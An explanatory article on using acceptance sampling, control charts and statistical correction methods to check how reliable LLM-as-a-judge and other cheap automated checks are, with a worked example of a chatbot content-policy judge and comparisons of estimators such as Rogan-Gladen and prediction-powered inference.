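# Statistical process control and sampling for verifying cheap automated checks, and detecting drift in model-based evaluation

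## What a cheap check is and what has to be verified

Companies that run chatbots, recommenders and content platforms handle far more text than people can read, so they leave most of the checking to software. A *cheap check* is an inexpensive automated test that an operator runs on every item. It may be a fixed rule, a small classifier, or a language model, usually called a *judge*, that reads each item and passes or fails it. A *reference check* is a slower, more expensive test that the operator trusts more, usually human review and sometimes a stronger model. The operator can afford to run it only on a sample. Statistical process control and acceptance sampling, two families of methods that engineers first developed for factories, let the operator use the sample results to decide how far to rely on the cheap check for everything else.

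Netflix has built a pipeline of this kind for the one-sentence explanations that accompany its recommendations. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, describe experiments in which a language model wrote hundreds of thousands of distinct explanations a week. LLM judges checked every explanation against criteria it had to meet before any member saw it, and human raters reviewed about 300 a week. Pinterest uses a language model to label a daily sample of content for policy violations. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, report that this is about fifteen times faster than human-only review and costs less than a tenth as much.

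When the reference check is also a model, the price gap is smaller than one might expect. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) prices a cheap judge at $0.000195 a call and a strong one at $0.00156, eight times as much. Checking 50,000 items would cost about $10 with the cheap judge and $78 with the strong one, so an operator checking that many items could run the strong judge on all of them. Human time is scarcer, and the operator needs it to find out whether the strong judge is any good.

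Such an operator has to decide how much reference checking is enough now, given the results so far, and how to notice if the cheap check later gets worse.

Teams commonly answer the first question loosely and often skip the second. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) criticises a routine in which a team collects expert ratings on a convenience sample, measures how often the judge agrees with them, and relies on the judge alone from then on if agreement clears some threshold. Kim objects that teams rarely justify the size of the validation sample, and that a single agreement figure can hide large differences between the things being rated. In a study of empathic communication that Kim cites, agreement between experts and models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 dimensions, measured by weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.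 Kim also finds very little guidance on how much human review a team should keep.

Even a sound validation can become outdated. Kong and colleagues point out that the catalogue, the recommendation algorithms and the users all keep changing, so agreement this month is weak evidence about agreement next month. Their own judge stayed within the range of the human raters in every weekly sample of a five-week test, so they argue for continued monitoring because of what could change, not because they saw a failure. The judge can change too. Li is concerned that the provider of a judge behind a commercial interface can update it without announcement. If quality scores then fall, the operator cannot tell from the scores whether the product got worse or the judge got stricter. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that deployment as a whole requires shifting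 attention from whether a given answer is good to whether the system's behaviour has changed, and treats this as a problem of statistical process control.

### Where the tools come from

Engineers in the Bell telephone system faced both problems with telephone equipment in the 1920s. Walter Shewhart, a physicist who worked for Bell's manufacturing arm and then for Bell Telephone Laboratories, sketched the first modern control chart in a memorandum. *How did Statistical Quality Control Begin?*, in the engineering handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, dates the memorandum to May 16, 1924. A *control chart* plots a statistic over time, with limits that show when it varies more than it would in a stable process.

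Shewhart (1931), in *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*, starts from a manufacturer who makes millions of the same thing but cannot make any two exactly alike. He illustrates this with handwriting. When someone writes the letter *a* repeatedly, every copy differs, but the copies stay within a range recognisable as that person's. He calls a phenomenon *controlled* when past experience lets us predict, at least within limits, how it will vary in future. The definition doesn't require the quality to be good. A judge that wrongly passes 5% of its items every week, with only chance variation, is in control in Shewhart's sense but unsuitable for an operator who can tolerate only 1%.

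Harold Dodge and Harry Romig, also at Bell Laboratories, worked on the other problem. *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (Dodge and Romig, 1929) opens with what they call a common question of everyday inspection work, "How Much Inspection?" In their setup, a producer submits goods in separate lots and a consumer has to accept or reject each lot. Their method uses probability theory to keep out bad lots at the least inspection expense. It is an early form of *acceptance sampling*, in which a whole batch is accepted or rejected based on the number of failures in a random sample.

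These methods apply to a judge if each verdict is treated as a manufactured part. The week's passed items are the lot, a wrong pass is a defective part, and the reference check is the inspection. The sampling arithmetic stays the same, but there is an extra layer of measurement. A factory inspector measures the part a machine made, whereas in a judged pipeline a person inspects the judge's measurement of the chatbot's answer. A rise in wrong passes can therefore start in the chatbot or in the judge, and the count alone is not enough to determine which.

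### The two-by-two table

The running example is an invented operator whose judge screens 50,000 chatbot answers a week for violations of the operator's policy. The judge passes 47,500 and flags 2,500. By the verdict of human review, which is the reference check, 0.5% of the passed answers are violations and 40% of the flagged answers are not. Human review can cover 300 answers a week. The operator tolerates violations in at most 1% of the passed answers.

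If reviewers could read all 50,000 answers, they would fill in this table (rounded to whole answers):

| | Reference check: acceptable | Reference check: violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge passes** | 47,262 | 238 (false passes) | 47,500 |
| **Judge flags** | 1,000 (false flags) | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| **Total** | 48,262 | 1,738 | 50,000 |

A *false pass* is an item that the cheap check passes and the reference check would fail. The table gives three rates that people often confuse, so their denominators matter.

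| Rate | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| False-pass rate | false passes ÷ all passed items | 238 ÷ 47,500 = 0.5% |
| Miss rate | false passes ÷ all truly bad items | 238 ÷ 1,738 ≈ 14% |
| Disagreement rate | (false passes + false flags) ÷ all items | 1,238 ÷ 50,000 ≈ 2.5% |

The same 238 answers look negligible in the first row and worrying in the second. Both figures are valid, but they measure different things. The false-pass rate is the share of answers reaching users that are violations, so the operator's tolerance refers to it. The miss rate is the share of all violations that the judge fails to catch. The operator cannot calculate it from passed answers alone, because most violations are among the flagged answers.

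The false-pass rate also depends on how many violations the chatbot produces. If that number doubles while the judge still misses 14% of violations and wrongly flags about 2% of acceptable answers, false passes double to 475. The judge passes about 46,000 answers, so the false-pass rate rises to just above 1%, which exceeds the operator's tolerance even though the judge has not changed. If the chatbot instead stays the same and the judge starts to miss 27% of violations, false passes also reach 475 and the false-pass rate is again about 1%.

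Disagreement is the easiest of the three rates to compute but the least useful for this operator, because it adds together errors that do very different amounts of harm. At Netflix, a good explanation that the judge rejects goes back for revision or, at worst, never appears, whereas a bad one that the judge passes reaches members. Kong and colleagues therefore gave the share of bad explanations caught (one minus the miss rate) three times the weight of the share of good ones passed when they tuned their judges. In the standing example, false flags make up four fifths of all disagreement. If false passes doubled and nothing else changed, disagreement would rise only from 2.5% to just under 3%. If false flags also fell by about 240 that week, disagreement would not change.

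The large number of false flags mostly reflects how rare violations are, rather than a poor judge. The judge wrongly flags only about 2% of acceptable answers, but there are 48,262 of those. Dobi and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which one item in a thousand violates a policy and the model wrongly flags one harmless item in a thousand. Roughly half of everything it flags is then harmless.

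Published audits need the same care with denominators. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that carry out long data analyses, reports a blind human audit of 450 of its judge's verdicts, 225 passes and 225 fails. People agreed with the judge on 419. The judge had passed 22 answers that people marked wrong and failed 9 that people marked right. The false-pass rate is therefore 22 of the judge's 225 passes, or 9.8%, and the miss rate is 22 of the 238 answers that people marked wrong, or 9.2%. The overall disagreement rate is 31 of 450, or 6.9%.

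Only the first of those figures, the false-pass rate, would carry over to a stream with a different mix of passes and fails, and only if the audited passes were typical of passes in general. The audit's sample was split evenly between passes and fails by design. If a judge had the same error rates among passes and among fails but passed 90% of its items, its false-pass rate would still be 9.8%, but its miss rate would be about 48%. The benchmark that Netflix used for tuning has a similar problem, because 54% of its examples were failures and failures are far rarer among the explanations the system generates. Kong and colleagues state that agreement on that benchmark does not measure defect rates on live traffic.

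### Random samples, false alarms and power

In practice, the operator has to infer the table's cells from 300 reviews. This works if the 300 are a *random sample*, meaning that they are chosen by chance and every item in the group of interest has a known, nonzero probability of being selected. For the false-pass rate, that group is the passed answers. A sample of 300 from all 50,000 answers would include about 15 flagged ones, which don't help estimate that rate.

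Audits that favour items on which a model reports low confidence can underrepresent errors among the confident ones, according to *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026). Sampling with unequal probabilities does not bias the estimate if the operator knows the probabilities and corrects for them. Pinterest, for example, samples more of the content that its safety models score as risky, then weights each sampled item by the inverse of its probability of selection, so that the estimate still covers everything users saw.

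Random audits can also compensate for a bad judge. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes a procedure that combines model verdicts with randomised human audits, and tests it with deliberately damaged judges. In one version of the test, all the judges failed together on about 8% of the items. The procedure's statistical guarantee still held because it depends on the random audits, not the judges' accuracy. The judges' quality affects only how efficiently the procedure uses its human labels.

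A random sample still varies by luck. At a false-pass rate of 0.5% the operator should expect 1.5 false passes in 300 passed answers, and at 1% it should expect 3. A week with 3 could easily come from either. To decide when a count is high enough to act on, statisticians start from a *null hypothesis*, a claim that they keep until the data speak strongly enough against it. Here it might be that the false-pass rate is still 0.5%. (An operator who wants permission to check less should start from the opposite claim, that the rate is above 1%, so that relaxing the checks takes evidence.)

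A *false alarm* is a signal that the null hypothesis is wrong when that hypothesis is true. *Power* is the probability of a signal when a change of a given size has happened. Suppose the operator raises an alarm in any week when reviewers find four or more false passes among 300 randomly chosen passed answers. If the rate stays at 0.5%, the alarm goes off by chance in about 6.5% of weeks, or three or four times a year. If the rate has doubled to 1%, the power in a single week is about 35%, and at 2% it is about 85%.

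Lowering the threshold to three false passes raises the chance of detecting a doubling to about 58%, but it also causes false alarms in 19% of weeks. With 300 reviews, no threshold on a single week's count can detect a doubling reliably and keep false alarms rare, because the expected counts, 1.5 and 3, are too close together. The operator can review more answers or combine evidence from several weeks.

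## Accepting or rejecting a batch from a sample

In the running example, the operator can review about 300 of the week's 47,500 passed answers and wants to know whether it can rely on the judge for the rest. It can decide with a *single sampling plan*, which consists of a sample size *n* and an acceptance number *c*. The operator draws *n* passed answers at random, has people review them and counts the false passes. It accepts the batch if there are *c* or fewer. Otherwise, it rejects the batch and has to deal with the unreviewed answers, for instance by running a stronger judge over all of them.

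NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* gives the probability of acceptance for a batch much larger than the sample. If the batch's true false-pass rate is *p*, the number of false passes *d* in the sample approximately follows the binomial distribution, so

P(accept) = Σ C(n, d) · pᵈ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵈ, summed over d = 0, 1, …, c

where C(n, d) is the number of ways to choose which *d* of the *n* answers are the false passes.

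With *c* = 0 the formula reduces to (1 − p)ⁿ, the probability that every answer in the sample is acceptable. The operator tolerates a false-pass rate of at most 1%, and the smallest *n* that makes 0.99ⁿ no larger than 5% is 299, so its 300 weekly reviews are just enough. If the true rate were 1% or higher, the chance of finding no failures in 299 answers would be less than 5%. In this sense, zero failures in 299 rules out a 1% false-pass rate at 95% confidence.

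The binomial formula treats draws as independent, which is slightly wrong because reviewers never read the same answer twice. The hypergeometric distribution is exact because it describes drawing without replacement from a finite batch. It lowers the required sample from 299 answers to 298 for a batch of 47,500, and to 258 for a batch of 1,000. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) recommends the hypergeometric for the small batches common in annotation work, and uses the binomial only when the sample is less than a tenth of the batch.

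The hypergeometric calculation also needs no assumption about how the errors arose. They can come in clumps, as long as the operator draws individual answers at random. Clumping matters if the operator draws whole conversations but counts each answer as a separate draw, or applies this week's result to next week's answers as well.

### The operating characteristic curve

The 299-answer plan protects users well, but it often rejects a good judge. The judge in the running example has a true rate of false passes of 0.5%, half of what the operator tolerates, yet the plan would accept it only about 22% of the time. To be accepted 95% of the time, it would need a rate of about 0.017%, or roughly eight false passes in 47,500.

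An *operating characteristic curve* plots the probability of accepting a batch against its true failure rate. The table gives points on the curves of three plans, each of which accepts a batch with a 1% false-pass rate about 5% of the time.

| True false-pass rate | n = 299, c = 0 | n = 473, c = 1 | n = 3,140, c = 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 0.25% | 47% | 67% | over 99.9% |
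| 0.5% | 22% | 32% | 95% |
| 0.75% | 11% | 13% | 43% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Allowing one false pass raises the number of reviews from 299 to 473, but raises the chance of accepting a judge with a 0.5% false-pass rate only from 22% to 32%. The first two plans fix only one point on the curve, at 1%. To accept good judges reliably as well, the operator has to fix two points. The *acceptable quality level* is a false-pass rate at which the operator wants to accept almost every batch, and the probability of rejecting such a batch is the *producer's risk*. The *rejectable quality level* is a rate at which the operator wants to reject almost every batch, and the probability of accepting such a batch is the *consumer's risk*.

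If the operator sets the two levels at 0.5% and 1% and both risks at 5%, it needs about 3,140 reviews and can allow 22 false passes. At 300 reviews a week that takes more than ten weeks, so the result describes the judge's record over that whole period and comes too late to hold back any particular batch. So many reviews are needed because the two levels are close together. If the operator expected the judge's rate to be 0.1%, it could use 628 reviews and allow two false passes. It would then accept such a judge about 97% of the time and still keep the consumer's risk, the chance of accepting a judge with a 1% rate, at 5%.

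ANSI, the US standards body, describes a 2026 edition of ISO 2859-1, the international standard for this kind of inspection. Its plans are organised by "acceptance quality limit", the highest defect percentage considered acceptable. A plan normally accepts most batches at that limit. For example, a plan NIST uses as an illustration, which samples 52 items and allows three failures, accepts 99.8% of batches that are 1% defective. An operator who wants to reject batches that are 1% defective could therefore choose the wrong plan by looking under 1%. The standard's second part is closer to what this operator needs, because its plans keep acceptance unlikely at a stated bad quality. *Conformity assessment of processes and lots in the framework of JCGM 106:2012* (2024) explains that the first part is for a continuing series of lots and the second for isolated ones.

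Someone has to choose the tolerance, because statistics can't determine it. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes certifying an AI system only if an upper bound on its failure rate is no higher than an acceptable failure probability, which the competent authority sets before testing begins. The 299-answer plan is the simplest case of such a rule, since a sample of 299 with no failures puts the 95% upper bound just under 1%.

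Rejecting batches also creates work. NIST gives a formula for the average amount of inspection when every rejected batch is checked in full. Under the 299-answer plan, an operator using the 0.5% judge would have to check about 37,000 of its 47,500 passed answers in an average week. That is too many for people to read, but a strong model could check them for about $74 per rejected batch at the price Li reports. The strong model's verdicts would also need checking.

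### An accepted batch has no measured error rate

Accepting or rejecting a batch is a yes-or-no decision and does not give the judge's exact error rate. A perfect judge would produce a clean sample of 299, but a judge with an error rate of 0.9% would also produce one about 7% of the time. The 299-answer plan rejects a judge with a satisfactory error rate of 0.5% in 78% of weeks. An operator that needs the rate has to estimate it with a different calculation.

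The consumer's risk differs from the probability that an accepted batch is bad, which also depends on how common bad batches are. Suppose nine weeks out of ten are bad, with a judge's rate of 1%, and the rest are good, with a rate of 0.5%. The 299-answer plan accepts about 5% of the bad weeks and 22% of the good ones, so about two thirds of the weeks it accepts are bad. If only one week in ten is bad, that share falls to about 2%, even though the plan and its stated risks are the same.

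*Plans for acceptance sampling by attributes when observations are destructive* (2025) distinguishes the chance of accepting a bad lot, which the isolated-lot standard limits, from the chance that an accepted lot is bad. Limiting the second is a Bayesian aim and requires some prior view of how often bad lots occur. The operator may have such a view for a judge with a long record of reviews, but mostly won't for a new one.

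### Sampling in stages

A single sampling plan requires the same number of reviews for every batch, even when the first hundred make the answer obvious. In *double sampling*, the operator reviews a first sample, accepts the batch if the sample is very good, rejects it if the sample is very bad, and draws a second sample only if the result lies in between. US food-inspection rules reproduced by CustomsMobile include a double sampling plan with a first sample of 228 containers. If inspectors need a second sample, they add 288 containers and accept the lot if no more than three of the 516 are defective.

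The operator could replace its 473-answer plan with a double sampling plan. It first reviews 350 answers, accepting the batch if it finds no false passes and rejecting it if it finds two or more. If it finds exactly one, it reviews another 164 and accepts only if all of those are clean. The consumer's risk at 1% is still 5%, and the 0.5% judge's chance of acceptance is almost the same, at 31%. For that judge, the *average sample number*, meaning the expected number of reviews before a verdict, drops about 15%, from 473 to about 400, though a batch that needs the second sample can take 514.

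Abraham Wald, a statistician who worked on the problem in the 1940s, took the idea further and allowed a decision after every item. His *sequential probability ratio test* keeps a running ratio of how likely the results so far would be at the rejectable rate to how likely they would be at the acceptable rate. With levels of 1% and 0.5%, the steps are:

1. Start the ratio at 1.
2. After a false pass, multiply it by 0.01 ÷ 0.005, which doubles it.
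3. After an acceptable answer, multiply it by 0.99 ÷ 0.995, which lowers it by about half a percent.
4. Reject when the ratio reaches 19, accept when it falls to 1/19, and otherwise review another answer.

The upper limit is one minus the consumer's risk, divided by the producer's risk (0.95 ÷ 0.05), and the lower limit is the consumer's risk divided by one minus the producer's risk. The test accepts a judge after 585 reviews if there are no false passes, and each false pass adds about 139 reviews to that number. It rejects a judge that makes five false passes in the first 108 reviews.

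Wald's approximate formulas, which give slight underestimates here, put the average at about 1,700 reviews if the true rate is 0.5% and about 1,400 if it is 1%, compared with 3,140 for the single plan with the same risks. A judge with a true rate of 0.1% would need about 680 on average. The reduction is smallest when the rate is between 0.5% and 1%. At around 0.7%, the average is close to 2,500, and an individual run can go on much longer. Klie and colleagues recommend stopping at the single plan's sample size and applying its acceptance number, which limits the number of reviews but makes the stated risks approximate.

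Even 1,700 reviews would take this operator nearly six weeks. It can pool those weeks only by treating them as one batch, and good results from one month can then mask bad results from the other two weeks.

### Sampling the passed pile

All of these plans assume that the sample comes from answers the judge passed. Reviewing flagged answers reveals nothing about false passes, even if staff read all 2,500 of them every week. A company might still be more inclined to review those answers, because users complain about them and someone has to handle the appeals. A sample from the whole stream is better, but most disagreements are false flags, so a plan that counted all disagreements would accept or reject the judge mostly on whether it is too strict.

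Lawyers faced this problem earlier in US litigation, where each side may have to search its own files for documents relevant to the case and hand them over. They can easily check whether the retrieved documents are relevant, but finding out what the search missed is hard. Roitblat (2007), in *Search and Information Retrieval Science*, recounts a 1985 study of a case with about 40,000 documents, whose attorneys estimated they had found more than 75% of the relevant ones. They had actually found about 20%, because people had written about the same accident in words the attorneys never thought to search for.

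Roitblat addressed this by sampling the documents the search had left behind. He called the relevant share of these documents *elusion*. If retrieved documents correspond to flagged answers and the rest to passed ones, elusion is the false-pass rate. His test accepts the search only if a random sample of the remaining documents contains no relevant ones. He computes the sample size as log(α) ÷ log(1 − p), where α is one minus the desired confidence and *p* is the highest tolerable elusion. This is the calculation that gave 299, solved for *n*. For 98% confidence and a 2% limit, it gives 194, which he rounds up to 200.

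If the sample contains a relevant document, Roitblat has the team revise the search and draw again until a sample is clean. He notes that repeated draws add a small chance of error, which a higher confidence level can offset. But the chance is small only if there are few repeats. If the operator's judge had a true rate of 1% and the operator kept drawing fresh samples of 299 without improving anything, the operator would get a clean sample within five attempts 22% of the time and within fourteen about half the time. A double plan avoids this because its designer accounts for the second sample when calculating the risks.

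Dimm (2017), in *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing*, criticises the zero-failure version of the test for this reason, and also for rejecting too much adequate work. When the test is set up to ensure that a search has found at least 70% of the relevant documents, it is more likely to reject than accept any search that found less than about 94%. He proposes a plan with up to five stages that samples from all the documents. In the version that tests whether a search found more or less than 75%, reviewers first sample at random until they have 25 relevant documents. They accept the search if it had retrieved at least 24 of them and reject it if it had retrieved 14 or fewer. Otherwise they continue to 50 relevant documents, then if necessary to 100, 200 and finally 400. On average, the test needs 50 relevant documents for a search that found 90%, and 272 for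 one that found exactly 75%.

Dimm's plan tests recall, which is one minus the miss rate, so it suits an operator whose tolerance refers to the share of violations caught. It requires more reviewing than the stage sizes suggest. In the running example, violations make up about 3.5% of all answers, so reviewers would have to read about 720 answers to find the first 25 violations. An elusion sample can't test recall by itself. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, a trade association for legal document review, warns that relying on one alone can overestimate recall. The operator's judge would have the same 0.5% false-pass rate if it had caught only 238 violations instead of 1,500 and so missed half of them.

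Dimm also worries that a reviewer who sees almost nothing but irrelevant documents may start marking borderline ones irrelevant too, and in a zero-failure test one such decision can change the result. An operator can reduce this risk by mixing some flagged answers, unmarked, into the reviewers' queue and excluding them from the count.

A 2023 patent case shows how people can misread an elusion result. Deal Genius sampled 2,397 documents that its searches had not retrieved and found two relevant ones. In *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms*, Favro, the special master whom the court had appointed to settle such questions, projected about 530 relevant documents in the full pile of 662,502. A further search term then turned up 28 documents, all relevant and none of them in the sample, and Favro took this as a reason to doubt the test. This is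 weak evidence against the test, because a random sample of that size would miss all 28 about 90% of the time, and the projection of 530 already implied that many relevant documents remained. His decision to order more searching still seems right, because a rate of 0.08% can leave hundreds of relevant documents in a pile that large.

Favro's stronger objection was that the pile contained many documents that should never have been there. Harmless items lower the rate without removing any misses. The same can happen with chatbot answers. Suppose 5% of the operator's passed answers concern medication, with a false-pass rate of 5%, and the rest have a rate of 0.26%. The overall rate is still about 0.5%, but half of all false passes are now about medication, and a sample of 300 contains only about 15 answers on that subject. A random sample still gives a valid verdict on the mixture, so tianpan.co's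 blog post *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output* (2026) goes too far in arguing that mixing different workflows in one lot "destroys the statistics". But the verdict doesn't extend to any part of the mixture, so an operator that cares about medication answers should make them a separate batch.

### Annotation batches and model-produced labels

Klie and colleagues believed they were the first to apply acceptance sampling to data annotation, where people label text or images and experts check a sample of the labels. They compared the sample sizes it needs with those needed for the usual approach, which estimates the error rate with a confidence interval. Their strict setting had an acceptable error rate of 1%, a rejectable error rate of 3%, a producer's risk of 1% and a consumer's risk of 10%. They simulated each plan 1,000 times on two datasets whose errors other researchers had counted.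 CoNLL 2003, which labels names in text, had errors in 6.4% of its sentences, and IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled by sentiment, had errors in 2.0% of its items.

| Method (strict setting) | Average checks, CoNLL 2003 | Average checks, IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval, assuming a 1% error rate | 803 | 992 |
| Single sampling | 585 | 682 |
| Double sampling, stopping early where possible | 361 | 683 |
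| Sequential sampling with a cap | 92 | 462 |

The plans rejected CoNLL 2003 almost every time, and the sequential test needed only 92 checks. On IMDB the verdicts were split, as they should be for an error rate between the two levels, and double sampling didn't reduce the number of checks. Klie and colleagues summarise the saving as up to 50% with the same statistical guarantees. The sample sizes support the saving better than the claim of equal guarantees, because a confidence interval provides an estimate of the error rate and an acceptance plan doesn't. In a more relaxed setting, the interval could even need fewer checks than single sampling on IMDB, at 260 against 305. The study used finished datasets with known errors, and Klie and colleagues say the methods still need a trial in real annotation projects.

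Their labels came from people. For labels and other output from models, tianpan.co proposes replacing random 10% reviews with a full system of lots, quality limits and operating characteristic curves. Research projects often check a sample without stating the risks. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for AI-assisted feedback on proposed US regulations, had a person check ten model-produced labels for each of eleven processing steps. The checker found the label correct in 97 of the 102 cases they could decide. That is reassuring about the labels as a whole, but even if all ten labels for a step were correct, that would rule out only error rates above 26% for that step at 95% confidence. The checker also saw the model's label before judging it, and the items were spread across label values rather than drawn as a simple random sample.

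*Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) applied an acceptance rule. After three language models screened the labels of existing datasets, a person checked 500 randomly chosen items, and a dataset counted as high quality if more than half of those items' original labels were correct. A sample of 500 is large enough to tell fairly reliably whether a dataset meets that threshold, but the threshold is too low, since a dataset could pass with nearly half of the sampled labels wrong.

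*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) decides whether to rely on the judge for each item instead of accepting or rejecting the whole batch. It uses human labels to set a threshold on the judge's uncertainty, so that with high confidence the error rate among the verdicts the judge gives stays below a chosen limit. When the judge is too uncertain, it searches the web, and if it is still too uncertain, the item goes to a person. An operator whose batch keeps failing could use this method to rely on the judge for the easier answers and have people check the rest. But the limit covers false passes and false failures together, so an operator worried about false passes would have to set the threshold on passed answers alone.

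## Estimating a check's errors and correcting its results

Counting the judge's flags can give an operator the wrong figure for the share of all chatbot answers that violate its policy. In the running example, the judge flags 5.0% of answers, but the true share of violations is about 3.5%. The judge's figure is too high because its 1,000 false flags far outnumber its 238 false passes. Running the judge on more answers would only make the 5.0% figure more precise. Human labels on a random sample can show how large the error is, and statisticians have several ways of using them to correct the estimate.

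Suppose reviewers label 300 answers chosen at random from all 50,000. The judge flagged 18 of these, of which 11 are violations, and passed 282, of which one is a violation. From the human labels alone, the estimated share of violations is 12 in 300, or 4.0%. The methods below combine these 300 labels with the judge's verdicts on the full week.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978. It uses two properties of the test. *Sensitivity* (*r*) is another name for recall, the share of truly bad items that the check flags. *Specificity* is the share of acceptable items that it passes, and one minus specificity is the *false-positive rate* (*f*). If θ is the true share of bad items, the share *q* that the check flags is

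q = rθ + f(1 − θ)

The first term is the correct flags and the second is the false ones. Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (q − f) ÷ (r − f)

In the sample, the judge flagged 11 of 12 violations and 7 of 288 acceptable answers, so *r* is about 91.7% and *f* about 2.4%. With *q* at 5.0%, the corrected estimate is 2.9%. The judge's true rates, 86.3% and 2.07%, would have given 3.5%. The estimate is sensitive to single labels. With six false flags among the 288 instead of seven, it would have been 3.3%.

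If a judge flags violations only slightly more often than acceptable answers, *r* − *f* is small, and dividing by it magnifies any sampling error in the numerator. The formula can even return a negative share if the estimate of *f* is higher than *q*.

### Double sampling and prediction-powered inference

Aaron Tenenbein, a statistician, proposed a different use of the same labels in 1970. His *double sampling* takes a large sample with cheap verdicts and a small subsample with both cheap and trusted ones. (It has nothing to do with the two-stage acceptance plans of the same name.) Instead of asking how often the judge flags a violation, the operator asks how often a flagged answer is a violation, and how often a passed one is:

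θ = (share flagged × share of flagged that are bad) + (share passed × share of passed that are bad)

Here that is 0.05 × 11/18 + 0.95 × 1/282, or 3.4%.

The benefit depends on *K*, the squared correlation between the judge's verdict and the human label. With *m* human labels and *N* judged items, the variance of the estimate is approximately θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − *K*)/*m* + *K*/*N*]. When *N* is very large, the operator needs 1 − *K* times as many human labels as it would without the judge. In the running example *K* is about 0.50, so the judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most about half, however many items it judges.

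*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, also works for numerical scores. The operator takes the judge's average over all items and subtracts the average gap between judge and human on the labelled sample. The judge made seven false flags and one false pass among the 300, so the gap is 6/300, or 2 percentage points, and the estimate is 3.0%. For a random sample this estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, but a bad judge makes it noisy. A refinement called PPI++ therefore adds a weight λ:

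θ = human average + λ × (judge's average on all items − judge's average on the labelled sample)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. The judge flagged 6.0% of answers in the sample but 5.0% over the week, so the sample had slightly too many flagged answers and the reviewers' 4.0% estimate should be lowered. For pass-or-fail verdicts on a very large pool, the best λ is the share of violations among flagged answers minus the share among passed ones. Here λ is about 0.61, which lowers the estimate to 3.4%, exactly the same as Tenenbein's.

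Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that for binary labels a well-tuned PPI++ is as precise in large samples as the maximum-likelihood estimate, and that no regular estimator can do better on the same data. Plain prediction-powered inference is less precise, and Rogan–Gladen is the least precise unless the judge is perfect. The table applies the variance formulas to the running example, where the true share is 3.5%. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate of that share.

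| Use of 300 human labels | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.06 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.06 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.90 |
| Double sampling or tuned PPI++ | 0.75 |
| Double sampling, with 80 flagged and 220 passed answers | 0.53 |

With the Rogan–Gladen correction, the operator gains almost nothing over ignoring the judge, even though the judge catches 86% of violations and wrongly flags only 2% of acceptable answers.

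### Dividing the labels between passed and flagged answers

In the last row of the table, people read a different selection of answers. A random sample of 300 contains only about 15 flagged answers, although most violations are in the flagged group. *Neyman allocation*, a rule from survey sampling, gives each group labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of the labels within it. If a share μ of a group is bad, that standard deviation is √(μ(1 − μ)). The product is 0.05 × 0.49, or 0.024, for flagged answers and 0.95 × 0.07, or 0.067, for passed answers. The flagged group should therefore get about 27% of the labels, or 80 of the 300. The operator samples at random within each group and combines the two results with Tenenbein's formula, using the known group sizes.

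This division is best for estimating the overall share of violations. Other targets need other divisions:

- For the false-pass rate, every label should go to the passed pile. The verdicts can't sharpen this estimate, because all passed answers have the same verdict. Moving 80 labels to the flagged pile raises the standard error of the false-pass rate from 0.41 to 0.48 percentage points. It also breaks the zero-failure plan, since a judge with a 1% false-pass rate would produce 220 clean reviews 11% of the time.
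- For the miss rate, about 95% of the labels should go to the passed pile, which is close to what a random sample does anyway.

The operator has to guess the error rates before dividing the labels, perhaps from a pilot sample. A wrong guess makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, as long as people sample at random within each pile. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* measured the effect of a poor division in simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to the MMLU-Pro question set, grouped by the model's stated confidence. With 200 labels, giving every confidence band the same number produced a typical error of 4.56 percentage points, because some bands held very few answers. Dividing the labels in proportion to band size cut the error to 2.46 points, and the ideal Neyman division cut it only slightly further, to 2.41. In the running example, by contrast, even an equal split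 of 150 and 150 would give a smaller error than a proportional one (0.58 against 0.75), because the small flagged pile is much less predictable than the other pile.

### When violations are rare

Pinterest's system measures the share of views, rather than items, that go to violating content, so it samples each item with a probability roughly proportional to its views times its risk score. Pinterest then weights the results, which corrects for this uneven sampling but not for the language model's labelling errors. Those errors remain in the estimate.

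In the example from Dobi and colleagues in which about half of all flags are false, 0.1% of views violate the policy and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. If it also catches 90% of violations, the measured rate is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1% × 99.9% ≈ 0.19%

which is 90% too high. Better recall would make the figure worse, since a model that caught every violation would overstate the rate by 100%. At a recall of 50% the excess would still be 50%. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts to minimise false positives while keeping recall above a floor.

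Rogan–Gladen corrects this exactly if the operator knows the false-positive rate *f*, but a rate of 0.1% is hard to measure. Even if the model flagged none of 1,000 harmless validation items, the 95% upper confidence limit on *f* would be 0.3%, three times the prevalence. To reduce the standard error to a tenth of the prevalence, an operator that samples items uniformly would need about 100,000 human labels without the model and about 135,000 with Rogan–Gladen. Double sampling would need about 57,000, or 12,000 with the best division between passed and flagged items. Reviewing 12,000 items at 300 a week would still take forty weeks.

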